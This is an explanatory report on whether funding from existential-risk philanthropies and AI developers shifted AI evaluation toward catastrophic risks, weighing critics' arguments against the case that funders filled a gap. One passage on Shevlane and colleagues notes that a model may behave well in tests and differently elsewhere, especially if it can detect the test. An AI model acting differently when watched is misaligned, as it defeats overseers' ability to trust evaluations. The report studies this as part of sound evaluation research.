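# Did Funding Skew AI Evaluation Toward Catastrophic Risks?

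## What was tested, who paid, and what the claim says

AI evaluation is the systematic testing of how an AI model or system behaves. An evaluation consists of the tasks, the conditions under which the model attempts them, and the scoring. The narrower term "benchmark" refers to a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Developers usually publish a batch of scores when they release a model. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that policymakers and users mostly rely on those published results instead of running their own tests. They are therefore unlikely to hear about a behaviour that nobody tests for.

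Between 2023 and 2025, philanthropies concerned with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) paid outside researchers to test what AI models can do, as did AI developers. Critics say this money shifted research toward biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own, and away from fairness, social harm and whether the products work properly. Defenders say very few people were testing for the most serious dangers and the money filled that gap.

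### Three kinds of test

Catastrophic-capability tests measure whether a model could cause mass harm, or help someone else cause it, mainly through biology, cyberattack or autonomous action. Funders often use the wider term global catastrophic risk (GCR). *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play*, a 2025 request for proposals from Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), defines GCR as a risk of harm on an enormous scale, such as a threat to billions of lives. A request for proposals is a public call in which a funder describes the projects it will consider funding.

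The most elaborate public example is a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) as well as the internet, and 76 to a group that had the internet with AI tools blocked. Neither group was given a protocol, so participants had to work out how to do five tasks, including growing cells and assembling DNA, which together stand in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

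Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit on its main measure. The AI group had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. But so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and it used models from mid-2025, which are well behind those now on sale.

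Social-impact evaluation covers bias, unequal performance across groups, harmful content, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of the people who label data. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) gives the simple example of an image generator that drew only Christian churches when asked for "a house of worship". To test for this, a researcher would write prompts that name no religion, generate many images from each, and count which faiths appear. The researcher would then have to decide what mix is acceptable, which requires a judgment beyond counting. Weidinger and colleagues say all evaluation involves such judgments, including the choice of what to test.

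Outside testers cannot measure some social impacts. Only the developer knows how much computing power a training run used or what it paid its content moderators, so this part of the category consists more of reports than of tests.

Everyday reliability means that a model gives correct and consistent results in ordinary use. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure it by running an AI agent (a model that takes actions with software tools) on the same task several times. If the agent succeeds in a fraction p of the runs, the task gets a consistency score of (2p − 1)², and these scores are averaged over all tasks. Two agents that each succeed half the time can therefore have very different consistency scores. If one always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, p is either 1 or 0 for each task and its consistency is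 1. If the other has an even chance on every task, p approaches one half over many runs and its consistency approaches 0. Both would have the same accuracy, but a user could plan around only the first.

The same researchers also rephrased instructions, for instance from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". They divided an agent's accuracy after rephrasing by its accuracy before, capping the result at 1, so an agent whose accuracy dropped from 80% to 60% would score 0.75. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

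### Where the categories overlap

Much of the dispute depends on how one sorts tests into these categories, and many tests fit more than one. The clearest case is SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark. Each task comes from a real issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives the code and a description of the problem, then writes a fix. Tests hidden from the model check that the fix works and breaks nothing else.

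Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes SWE-bench Verified, the cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, as a test of the skills that everyday coding products need. OpenAI
created it partly out of concern about catastrophic risk. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company was using SWE-bench to track "Model Autonomy", one of the risk categories in its policy on severe harms, and found that faulty tasks made models look weaker than they were. It hired 93 software developers to screen the tasks and kept 500. The best score for GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, rose from 16% on the original to 33.2% on the new set. The whole industry went on to use SWE-bench Verified to compare coding products.

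Coefficient Giving lists automated AI research among the capabilities relevant to global catastrophe because a system that could do the work of top AI researchers and engineers might speed up AI development faster than society could adapt. Writing and repairing code, which SWE-bench tests, is a large part of that work but not all of it. In the same call, the funder also prefers tests of specific dangerous capabilities to tests of general precursors such as coding skill. The call could therefore be cited to support either putting SWE-bench in the catastrophic category or leaving it out, depending on how strictly one sorts.

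Grant records are ambiguous in the same way. Open Philanthropy paid for a software-engineering benchmark at Princeton University, led by Karthik Narasimhan, a co-creator of SWE-bench, and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Another of its grants went to a Princeton project on AI research capabilities under Arvind Narayanan, who also co-wrote the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, so a researcher can evidently work on both sides of the supposed divide.

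The cybersecurity benchmark *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, in which contestants find a weakness in a system and exploit it to retrieve a secret string. Attackers need that skill, as do the defenders whom companies hire to find holes before criminals do, so a high score is evidence of both danger and usefulness.

The three categories also don't cover everything. SWE-bench Verified measures the success rate on ordinary work, which Rabanser and colleagues argue is not a measure of reliability. General capability benchmarks like this form a large group, and a count that assigns them all to one side will create or erase a tilt. They also vary in quality. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark, citing growing contamination, meaning that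 the problems had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

### Who paid, and when

Existential-risk philanthropies, chief among them Open Philanthropy, paid for tests that might give early warning of extreme capabilities. Developers paid partly because their own policies tie decisions to test results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Governments paid through bodies such as the British and American AI safety institutes, which tested some leading models before release. Foundations concerned with rights and social harm, such as Ford and MacArthur, support work on discrimination,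 surveillance and labour.

The payer and the tester are often different parties. A first-party evaluation is one the model's developer reports, and a third-party evaluation is one anyone else reports, whoever paid for it. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offered to fund outside evaluators, it was offering to pay for third-party evaluations. According to GrantExec, a site that lists grants, the offer covered harmful content and societal impacts as well as weapons and cyber risks.

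Two of the funders of the laboratory trial in biology, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body founded by leading developers) and Sentinel Bio (a biosecurity grantmaker), each had one seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that they consulted funders on aspects of the design but gave them no authority over it.

The main events fall within two years:

- October 2023: Weidinger and colleagues closed their survey of existing safety evaluations, which makes it a useful picture of the field just before the first of the calls below.
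- November 2023: Open Philanthropy opened a call for benchmarks that test LLM agents on consequential real-world tasks.
- May 2024: At a summit in Seoul, governments set up a network of AI safety institutes and 16 companies signed safety commitments. Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* dates the Princeton software grant to the same month.
- July 2024: Anthropic announced its funding for outside evaluators, as Data Phoenix's *Anthropic launches an initiative to fund third-party AI evaluations* reported. Open Philanthropy closed its first call.
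- August 2024: OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, and Zhang and colleagues published Cybench.
- February 2025: Open Philanthropy opened a second call, this time for better capability evaluations, with a focus on global catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy set the deadline at 1 April.

### The claim in five questions

No single author seems to argue the whole claim about evaluation funding from end to end. The claim is a reconstruction that joins arguments from several critics, each of whom holds some of it, and it is easier to judge in pieces:

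1. Did these funders favour catastrophic risks? Their calls for proposals and lists of grants are direct evidence.
2. Was their money large enough to matter? This depends on what everyone else spent, including governments and the developers' own testing teams.
3. Did the composition of research change? Composition is the share of money or output that goes to each kind of evaluation. The two measures can diverge, since eight weeks in a laboratory with 153 paid participants costs far more than a set of written prompts, and each may end up as one paper.
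4. Did the money cause the change, and did it displace other work?
5. Was the result worse than the alternative? This one needs a judgement about how likely and how severe the catastrophic risks are, and about the harms that other tests would have caught.

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't require answering yes to the next. A cancer charity favours cancer research, but that alone doesn't show it has distorted medicine. A funder might openly favour research on catastrophic risks and still spend too little to change what the field studies. The field might also have changed for other reasons. Models became better at biology and coding, which gave researchers something new to measure, and companies wrote policies that required measurements. Even if the money drew people away from fairness research, someone who thinks catastrophic risks are grave and neglected could consider the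 change worthwhile.

The point about composition is the easiest to misunderstand, so an invented example may help. Suppose researchers publish 100 evaluations in one year and 200 evaluations two years later.

| Kind of test | First year | Two years later | Share in first year | Share two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic capability | 10 | 60 | 10% | 30% |
| Social impact | 40 | 60 | 40% | 30% |
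| Everyday reliability | 50 | 80 | 50% | 40% |

Every kind of work grew. Social-impact evaluation grew by half, but its share fell from 40% to 30% because catastrophic-capability testing grew sixfold. Counts and shares are both needed to show that social-impact work expanded while becoming a smaller part of the total.

Displacement is a fall in one kind of work that would not have happened without the money for another kind. The table shows no fall. Even if the later figure for social impact were 30 instead of 60, the new money might not have caused the fall, since a foundation could have closed its fairness programme that year. Showing displacement would take more specific evidence, such as research groups that dropped fairness projects to take grants for biosecurity work.

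The number of social-impact evaluations can also grow while new grants for other work hold it back. Suppose researchers had been on course to produce 75, but projects funded by the new grants hired enough of them away that only 60 appeared. That would be 15 fewer than without the grants, even though the count rose. The 75 can only be estimated, and the estimate might instead be lower than 60. If the grants also paid for software and methods that fairness researchers borrowed, those researchers might have produced only 50 evaluations without them.

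## The case that funders pulled evaluation toward catastrophic risk

Few critics discuss evaluation on its own. Most write about AI safety as a field, including who funds it, who works in it and which dangers its members have taught governments to fear. Testing is a large part of the field's work, so their arguments plausibly extend to evaluation, but the critics mostly don't make that connection themselves. They also differ on what went wrong. Some say catastrophic risk took up too much public attention, which could happen without any change in research. Others say grants changed what researchers do.

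### Attention, agendas and money

In May 2023 hundreds of professors and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The following month Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, complained that a ghost story was distracting regulators from the problem they needed to solve. Deborah Raji, who researches the auditing of algorithms, said it drew people away from problems they could start working on immediately. After reviewing the literature on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) similarly argue in *AI going rogue?* that speculation about the worst possible outcome hinders the regulation of existing harms.

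These complaints are about attention and policy, and a legislature can spend a year worrying about extinction without any laboratory changing its plans. Governments had not been ignoring ethics either. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's history of the funders and organisations concerned with extreme AI risk, finds that government documents on AI overwhelmingly include large sections on ethics.

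In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts resources as well as legislators' attention. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument and list talent, funding and attention as finite. They describe the argument without taking a side. They also say that safety benchmarks increasingly reproduce the split between safety research and ethics research, which is one of the few recent statements about evaluation in particular. But they attribute the split mainly to disagreements over risk, evidence and moral priority rather than to funders.

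In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson object to the research agenda itself. They argue that its technical focus leaves critical questions unanswered and that only a "sociotechnical" approach is adequate, meaning one that studies a model together with the people and institutions around it. Their objection would stand even without philanthropic funding. Lazar also doesn't seem to want a smaller safety field. In November 2023 he co-organised a meeting that brought safety researchers together with people who work on fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024).

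Among the critics, Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society, says the most about grants. She and her colleagues wrote *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), which treats AI safety as a community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine how the community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They trace its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. In their account, a large infusion of money in 2022 from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund helped bring those ideas into the mainstream. The fund collapsed when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. This was before the evaluation calls of 2023 to 2025, so the fund's grants could at most have created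 favorable conditions for them.

Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed Ahmed and three other contributors to a journal issue on AI and power. One of them, Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society, described a recruitment funnel that uses money to draw scientists and policy staff into a single ideology. He said that nonprofits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. He gave no source for the figure, and such fellowships fund influence over policy rather than the development of benchmarks. He also thinks most work in AI is already practical and well grounded but lacks the money, attention and coherence of the other camp, which is a weaker claim than saying that funders pulled the field off course.

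Another contributor, Émile Torres, makes the broadest claim, developed with the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. The two group transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and several related ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL. Torres argues that this movement, more than the profit motive, explains why people founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is right, the developers and the philanthropists share a worldview and would probably want the same tests. The inference about tests is this report's, and Torres did not make it in the interview.

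These arguments suggest that money or influence could have shifted evaluation toward catastrophic risk through eligibility rules, careers, default benchmarks, developers' interests, and the meaning of the word "safety".

### Eligibility rules

A call for proposals can affect research before the funder pays anyone. A professor who needs money for two doctoral students reads the call, sees which subjects qualify, and writes the proposal most likely to win. She can do this without changing her opinions or even noticing the funder's. Ahmed told Hendrix about computer science professors who used FTX Future Fund money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching. Ahmed said they thought of it as a grant from somewhere and did not look into the ideological project behind it.

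The mechanism should be strongest for researchers like these. A grant changes the work of someone who would otherwise have spent the year on medical chatbots, while someone already convinced that AI could end civilisation would probably have studied dangerous capabilities anyway, with less money.

If proposals clustered on the subjects a call names, that would be only weak evidence that its eligibility rules steered research. One 2023 call excluded fairness proposals, so a lack of fairness grants under it wouldn't show what researchers wanted to do. Stronger evidence would be people with no history in biosecurity or cybersecurity taking up those subjects soon after a call and dropping them when the money ran out. Applicants who narrowly missed a grant would make a good comparison group. If most of them built the benchmarks they had proposed with other funding, the call had little effect on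 their choice of subject.

### Careers and organisations

Grants also pay for people, who stay in a field longer than any one project. Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy had made $330 million in grants by 2023 for AI risk as a whole, not just evaluation. The money went to training for young researchers, conferences, fellowships, internships, academic work, independent researchers and new organisations. Even if no university department recognised the subject, a student could take an online course on AI risk, join a six-month programme such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, and then find a job at a nonprofit that relies on the same circle of donors.

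This infrastructure also produced evaluators. Paul Christiano, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left to found the Alignment Research Center, which incubated an organisation to test developers' systems, now called METR. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* observes that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but perhaps also gave up some of academia's strengths. For evaluation, the worry would be that the people who design a test, review it and decide whether to fund the next one all learned which dangers matter from the same teachers.

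Campos and Schiff give two further reasons why such a community might lean towards technical tests. The community defined AI risk early on as a set of technical problems, which narrowed the range of people who seemed relevant. And its funders like evidence, but there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from, so they depend on indirect indicators. Scores on dangerous-capability tests are among the few indicators available, so a grantmaker in that position would understandably want more of them.

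If funding tilted evaluation toward catastrophic risk by shaping careers, many alumni of the funded programmes should work on testing teams in companies and governments, and they should keep testing for the same risks after their first grants end. But people who already fear catastrophe are the ones who apply to these programmes, so their later jobs may reflect what they believed before they joined. Tracking applicants just above and below the admissions cut-off would help separate the effect of the training from that of earlier beliefs, since both groups wanted to do the work but only one got the training.

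Campos and Schiff also describe frequent disagreement within the AI safety community. Some members want to halt advanced AI development, while others want to use language models to automate safety research. They have also argued over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Some say it sped up the development of dangerous technology, while others say OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and the grant at least gained Open Philanthropy some influence. These disputes fit poorly with the description of AI safety as a "near-monoculture", a phrase Campos and Schiff take from Lazar and Nelson. But the critics' argument only requires agreement on which risks to test for, and people can agree on that while disagreeing about strategy.

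The argument over the OpenAI grant also applies to evaluation. If Open Philanthropy had not paid for a given dangerous-capability test, a developer or a government might have paid for a similar one. In that case, Open Philanthropy's funding changed only who ran the test and perhaps how soon.

Limited evidence also suggests that money doesn't steer researchers very closely. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a tally posted on the forum LessWrong, found that funding and scientific attention were systematically mismatched. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, had about 37 times as much attention as its roughly $1 million in funding would suggest. But a total that small must leave out most of what developers pay their own interpretability teams, so the mismatch could come from gaps in public records, which makes the tally weak evidence against the critics.

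### Default benchmarks

A benchmark can stay in use after the grant that paid for it ends. Once a team releases the tasks and scoring code for free, anyone can test a model and compare its score with other people's results. Peer reviewers begin to ask for that score, and developers include it when they announce a model. A researcher who wants to measure something different then has to build a new test and explain why the usual one isn't suitable.

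*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* supports the general idea that benchmarks can steer AI research. It uses interviews, archives and computational analysis covering 1956 to 2021 to trace how the field went from relying on weak versions of peer review and citation to a formal system of benchmarking, and it treats such systems as a force that sets a field's direction. The period ends before the grants at issue here, so the study can't show whether these funders' benchmarks had that effect.

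Evidence of a funder's wider influence would include funded benchmarks appearing in the results tables that developers publish with new models, and in the work of researchers who never had a grant from the same source, preferably years after the money ran out. One would also want to know whether benchmarks of similar quality without a wealthy sponsor spread more slowly.

SWE-bench Verified fits some of this pattern because it came partly from OpenAI's tracking of severe risks. But companies that sell coding assistants would have had good reason to report a coding score even if OpenAI had never worried about autonomy. The more natural lesson is that commercially useful tests spread. Tests of whether a model can help a novice grow a virus, or of which faiths appear in pictures of a house of worship, have no such market.

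The form of a test may matter as much as who sponsors it. A coding test can be scored by whether the software passes hidden checks, but a bias test depends on a judgement of what is fair. Roytburg and Miller use the term "scoping argument" for a standard engineering objection to AI ethics, that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into something one can build into a model. If fairness is harder to score, a field that relies on scores will tend to neglect it whoever is paying. Critics of funding could reply that turning a hard measurement problem into a usable test takes money, and that the money went elsewhere. That reply holds only where the obstacle is a lack of labour, because a grant can't settle what counts as fair.

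### Developers' interests

Tests for future dangers may suit AI companies better than tests for present harm. If a developer pays for a study that finds its model could not help someone make a biological weapon, the company has good news to publish. A study showing that the same model marks down job applicants from one ethnic group would give a regulator or plaintiff evidence to use immediately. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns of "safety-washing," in which developers can talk constantly about safety while resisting effective regulation because the term covers only future catastrophe.

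If this explanation is right, a company would spend more on testing for catastrophic capabilities while cutting work on the harms of its current products. Lazar and Nelson reported roughly this pattern in 2023, when major companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting their "trust and safety" teams. Cost-cutting could also explain the layoffs. Stronger evidence would be a company publishing its weapons tests in detail, withholding the labour and computing data that only it has, and lobbying for rules on future models but against rules on existing ones.

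Not all developers acted as though talk of catastrophe helped them. Two executives made the same complaint as the critics. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned in November 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, had called it absurd to spend so much time debating extinction. Tests for catastrophic capabilities can also cost a developer money if a worrying result delays a release, as can happen under OpenAI's framework. And Anthropic offered to pay for outside tests of societal impacts too.

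The developers' motives could show in how they treat a test that delays a profitable product. A company that wanted only a good reputation would be tempted to weaken the test, while one whose leaders believed in the danger, as Torres thinks many do, would be more likely to keep it.

Philanthropists have their own ties to the industry. Campos and Schiff borrow a comparison with environmental activists who are close friends with oil executives. They see a real potential for conflicts of interest, because core organisations may avoid funding anything too hostile to AI leaders. In evaluation, that would mean favouring tests that developers welcome over tests that might embarrass them.

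### The meaning of "safety"

In the autumn of 2023 the White House issued an order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and Britain and the United States announced new safety bodies. In response, Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* took up the suggestion that "AI safety" names a community rather than a concept. If so, a government that asks for safety tests will tend to get the tests this well-connected group knows how to run, even if its ministers were concerned about biased welfare decisions.

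*What Is AI Safety?* describes what would happen if everyone accepted the narrow definition of AI safety. Projects on present or lesser harms would automatically get lower priority, and experts on those harms would lose their place in political discussions. Anyone studying current systems would have to show that the work reduced the risk of some future catastrophe before it counted as safety research. The argument is hypothetical, so it doesn't show that the field has adopted the narrow definition.

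The definition could affect how people test as well as what they test for. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes a tradition, dating to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960, that sees existential risk as coming from capable machines themselves, apart from how people use them. On that view, it makes sense to examine a model alone. But many social harms only appear when a particular landlord, teacher or police force starts using it.

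One could check whether the meaning of "safety" has narrowed by comparing safety institutes' official remits with the tests they publish, or by seeing whether bias researchers have stopped calling their work safety. Weidinger and colleagues still used the word broadly in 2023, in the title of a survey that covered bias and misrepresentation. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues tested people using models, so catastrophic-risk research does not always study models in isolation.

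### Does the funder's motive matter?

Much of this criticism is about where ideas and money came from, but a suspect origin doesn't show that the work is bad. If a benchmark has broken tasks or a misleading score, another researcher can find the fault by running it, whoever paid for it. Judging work by its funders would also count against fairness research, since the Ford and MacArthur foundations have causes they want to advance too.

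*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) acknowledges funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, and from DARPA, the American military's research agency. It cites work on AI ethics and sociotechnical methods as well as on catastrophe. Funding from two such different sources doesn't suggest one particular bias.

The biology trial is a harder case. Ahmed told Hendrix that instructions for bioweapons have been on the internet since it began, and pointed to arguments that the physical work is the real obstacle. The trial by Hong and colleagues tested that physical work and found no significant benefit from AI. A funder worried about biological attacks had no obvious reason to want that result, but AI companies, whose industry body also helped fund the trial, did have one. The funders' seats on the advisory board justify a close look at the design and at what the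 researchers reported, but they don't justify rejecting the result.

A funder's motive matters more when we judge many studies together than when we judge one. A funder could pay for ten excellent studies of biological risk and none of biased hiring, and checking the ten for errors wouldn't reveal the gap. This is the critics' best argument, and it doesn't depend on anyone having done bad science or acted in bad faith.

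Judging whether funders pulled evaluation toward catastrophic risk requires knowing who paid for what. Ahmed said that some members of the community discuss online how to play down a project's links to effective altruism, and she contrasted this with the disclosures expected of research funded by the tobacco industry. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* and the biology trial both name their funders, so the practice she describes is not universal. But when researchers don't name their funders, readers can't tell from the published papers how much of the field a single donor supports.

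## The case that funders filled a gap

In early 2023, researchers could choose from published tests for racial bias, toxic language and copied text in language models, but they had very few tests for whether a model could help someone plan a terrorist attack. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed adding the missing tests to the existing ones. It cited fairness research as an example to follow, because early findings of gender and racial bias had helped open new areas of study.

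The 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and nonprofits, and published six months before Open Philanthropy opened its first call. They counted a risk as extreme if it could kill tens of thousands of people, do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or disrupt society on a comparable scale, for instance by starting a war between states. In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, yet very few tests covered harm on that scale.

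Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to measure both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. A model might be capable of helping someone attack a power grid and still refuse every such request. Inclination is hard to establish because good behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, especially if the model can detect the test. Their rule of thumb was that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or had harmful aims of its own. This rule helps explain why so much of the later work measured capabilities.

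### What Open Philanthropy said was missing

In its November 2023 call, Open Philanthropy cited that paper and argued that almost no benchmark measured progress toward extreme capabilities. Most benchmarks consisted of self-contained questions for chatbots. A few tested agents, but often in video games or text adventures, which may have little to do with the real world. Most of the other agent benchmarks used simple tasks, such as finding a fact on a website. Even a perfect score on these tasks wouldn't show how close an agent was to doing a skilled professional's job, stealing billions of dollars or automating AI research.

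Open Philanthropy also hoped to settle a disagreement among experts about AI agents. Some expected agents to outperform people at nearly everything within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. In an earlier forecasting tournament, sceptical and worried experts had predicted the same scores on two popular benchmarks despite disagreeing about the danger, so those scores could do little to settle the question. Open Philanthropy wanted tests hard and realistic enough that a high score would make sceptics take catastrophe more seriously and a low score would reassure worried experts for now.

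By February 2025 some tests existed, and the British and American AI safety institutes had used two benchmarks from the first call, Cybench and the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, to examine leading models before release. But Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) now argued that governments and companies were relying on tests that were too immature. One Claude model already matched or beat human experts in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. The tests could sometimes rule out a danger, but a high score was not convincing evidence of one.

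### Promises that depend on tests

The 2025 call gave if-then commitments as a prominent example of this reliance. In such a commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay release or further development if the safeguards aren't ready.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a hypothetical model that could coach someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. With that coaching, the person would have a better than one-in-ten chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer promises to release such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice, and to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet those conditions must not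 release the model or even keep it.

People can support the same promise even if they disagree about whether dangerous models are coming. Those who expect such models next year expect the safeguards to start soon, while those who doubt the models will ever exist expect the promise to require little more than the tests.

This depends on knowing whether a model has the capability. Researchers can't test that directly by having novices build and release a weapon, some with AI and some without. A laboratory trial with harmless stand-ins, like the one by Hong and colleagues, can approximate that experiment, but it is slow and expensive. In 2024 most evaluators used much simpler tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these tests probably couldn't guide someone through making a weapon, so a low score can justify leaving off the extra safeguards. A high score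 is harder to interpret, because the model may know the facts and still be no help with laboratory work.

Testers can underestimate a model's capabilities if they prompt it badly or give it no tools, and overestimate them if it memorised similar problems in training. One remedy is to start the safeguards when a model comes near the threshold instead of when it has clearly crossed it.

Anthropic (2026) ran into these problems with its own if-then policy. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the evidence remained ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such trials end.

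Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters for dangerous requests, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but that mostly didn't happen. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy around commitments it considered more realistic. Open Philanthropy was therefore right that the tests weren't ready. It is much less certain whether more money could make them ready before the next generation of models appeared.

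A critic could add that people close to the funder helped create the demand that its grants then met. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie paper, worked with METR on if-then commitments in 2023 and announced in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) that he had left Open Philanthropy. Still, the idea has support well beyond that circle. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* notes that the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among those who recommended if-then commitments in *Science*. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had published safety policies by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to explain publicly how they set and assess such thresholds.

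These arguments can support four separate defences of the funding, and each can fail without the others.

### The work was neglected

Funders look for neglected problems because researchers should learn more from the first few tests of a danger than from another test of a familiar one. This defence holds only if few people were already testing for catastrophic risks and few were about to start.

Developers also complained of a shortage of good tests. Anthropic argued in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) that the industry needed effective outside testing of its leading systems. That summer it offered to pay for such tests and said that demand for good safety evaluations was outpacing supply, as PYMNTS's *AI Evaluation Initiative Could Boost Commercial Adoption* reported. AIwire's *Anthropic Pushes for Third-Party AI Model Evaluations* (2024) described existing tests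 as generally too simple or having answers readily available online. Anthropic had a stake in this claim because it needed good evaluations to carry out its own policy.

Whether catastrophic-risk testing was neglected depends on what one counts. In early 2023, almost no tests were designed with mass harm in mind, but many more measured skills that an attacker would need, such as programming or chemistry. Counting money or staff instead of tests could give a different answer.

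Other gaps existed too. Shevlane and colleagues left out harms that depend mainly on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. They also left out harm from models that do important work badly, because they thought existing tests of accuracy and robustness would be the most relevant. Even dozens of bias benchmarks would not measure what happens when a welfare office starts using a chatbot, so a critic could accept everything Shevlane and colleagues wrote about weapons and still say that nobody was measuring it.

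The claim that catastrophic risks were neglected also weakened over time. By late 2025, according to METR's count, biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research had become the dangers named most often in developers' safety policies, while only Cohere and NVIDIA named discrimination. Most of these policies deal with severe risks, so omitting discrimination doesn't show that a company had stopped testing for bias. But biological and cyber risks are hard to describe as overlooked when so many leading developers had promised to address them.

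The 2025 call rests on the narrower, and fair, claim that the available tests were too easy. The best models scored below 2% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath when it came out, and by the time of the call OpenAI was reporting 25%. However, this kind of gap reopens whenever models improve, so a funder could keep finding one indefinitely, even in a crowded field.

### The money was additional

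A defender of the funders could argue that grants for catastrophic-capability testing took nothing from fairness research because the money would never have gone there. Open Philanthropy didn't make this argument in its two calls.

The way the funder classified its grants gives this case some support. It paid Carnegie Mellon University for a benchmark of web-based tasks done by software engineers, managers and accountants. Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Mellon University — Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks* lists even this grant under potential risks from advanced AI. If the funder divides its budget the same way, the money for a rejected benchmark would probably have gone to another project on AI risk. But the classification doesn't prove that the funder couldn't move money between programmes.

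The defence is weaker for developers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the company's work on catastrophic risks as complementary to its work on bias, misinformation and toxicity, but this is a statement of intent. A company pays for both kinds of work, and the same engineers can often do either, so only its staffing and budget records would show whether one kind grew at the other's expense.

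Even entirely new money can hire people who would otherwise have studied bias. Many critics also object more fundamentally to the donor's decision not to fund fairness research, which is why the money would not have gone there anyway. Additionality answers the charge that a funder took money away from fairness, but not the charge that a very rich funder chose the wrong cause.

If governments or companies would soon have paid for the same tests without the grants, then the grants filled less of a gap, but they also did less to skew the field toward catastrophic risks.

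### The harms are severe enough to justify early testing

A company can often correct a biased hiring tool once someone notices the pattern, though too late for the people it has already rejected, but nobody can recall an engineered virus. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper recommends if-then commitments mainly for dangers like the virus, where prevention matters most. It says that monitoring and reacting may work better for harms that build up through many small incidents. Some safeguards also take a long time to build, particularly security strong enough to keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model, so they may arrive too late if developers wait for proof of danger before starting.

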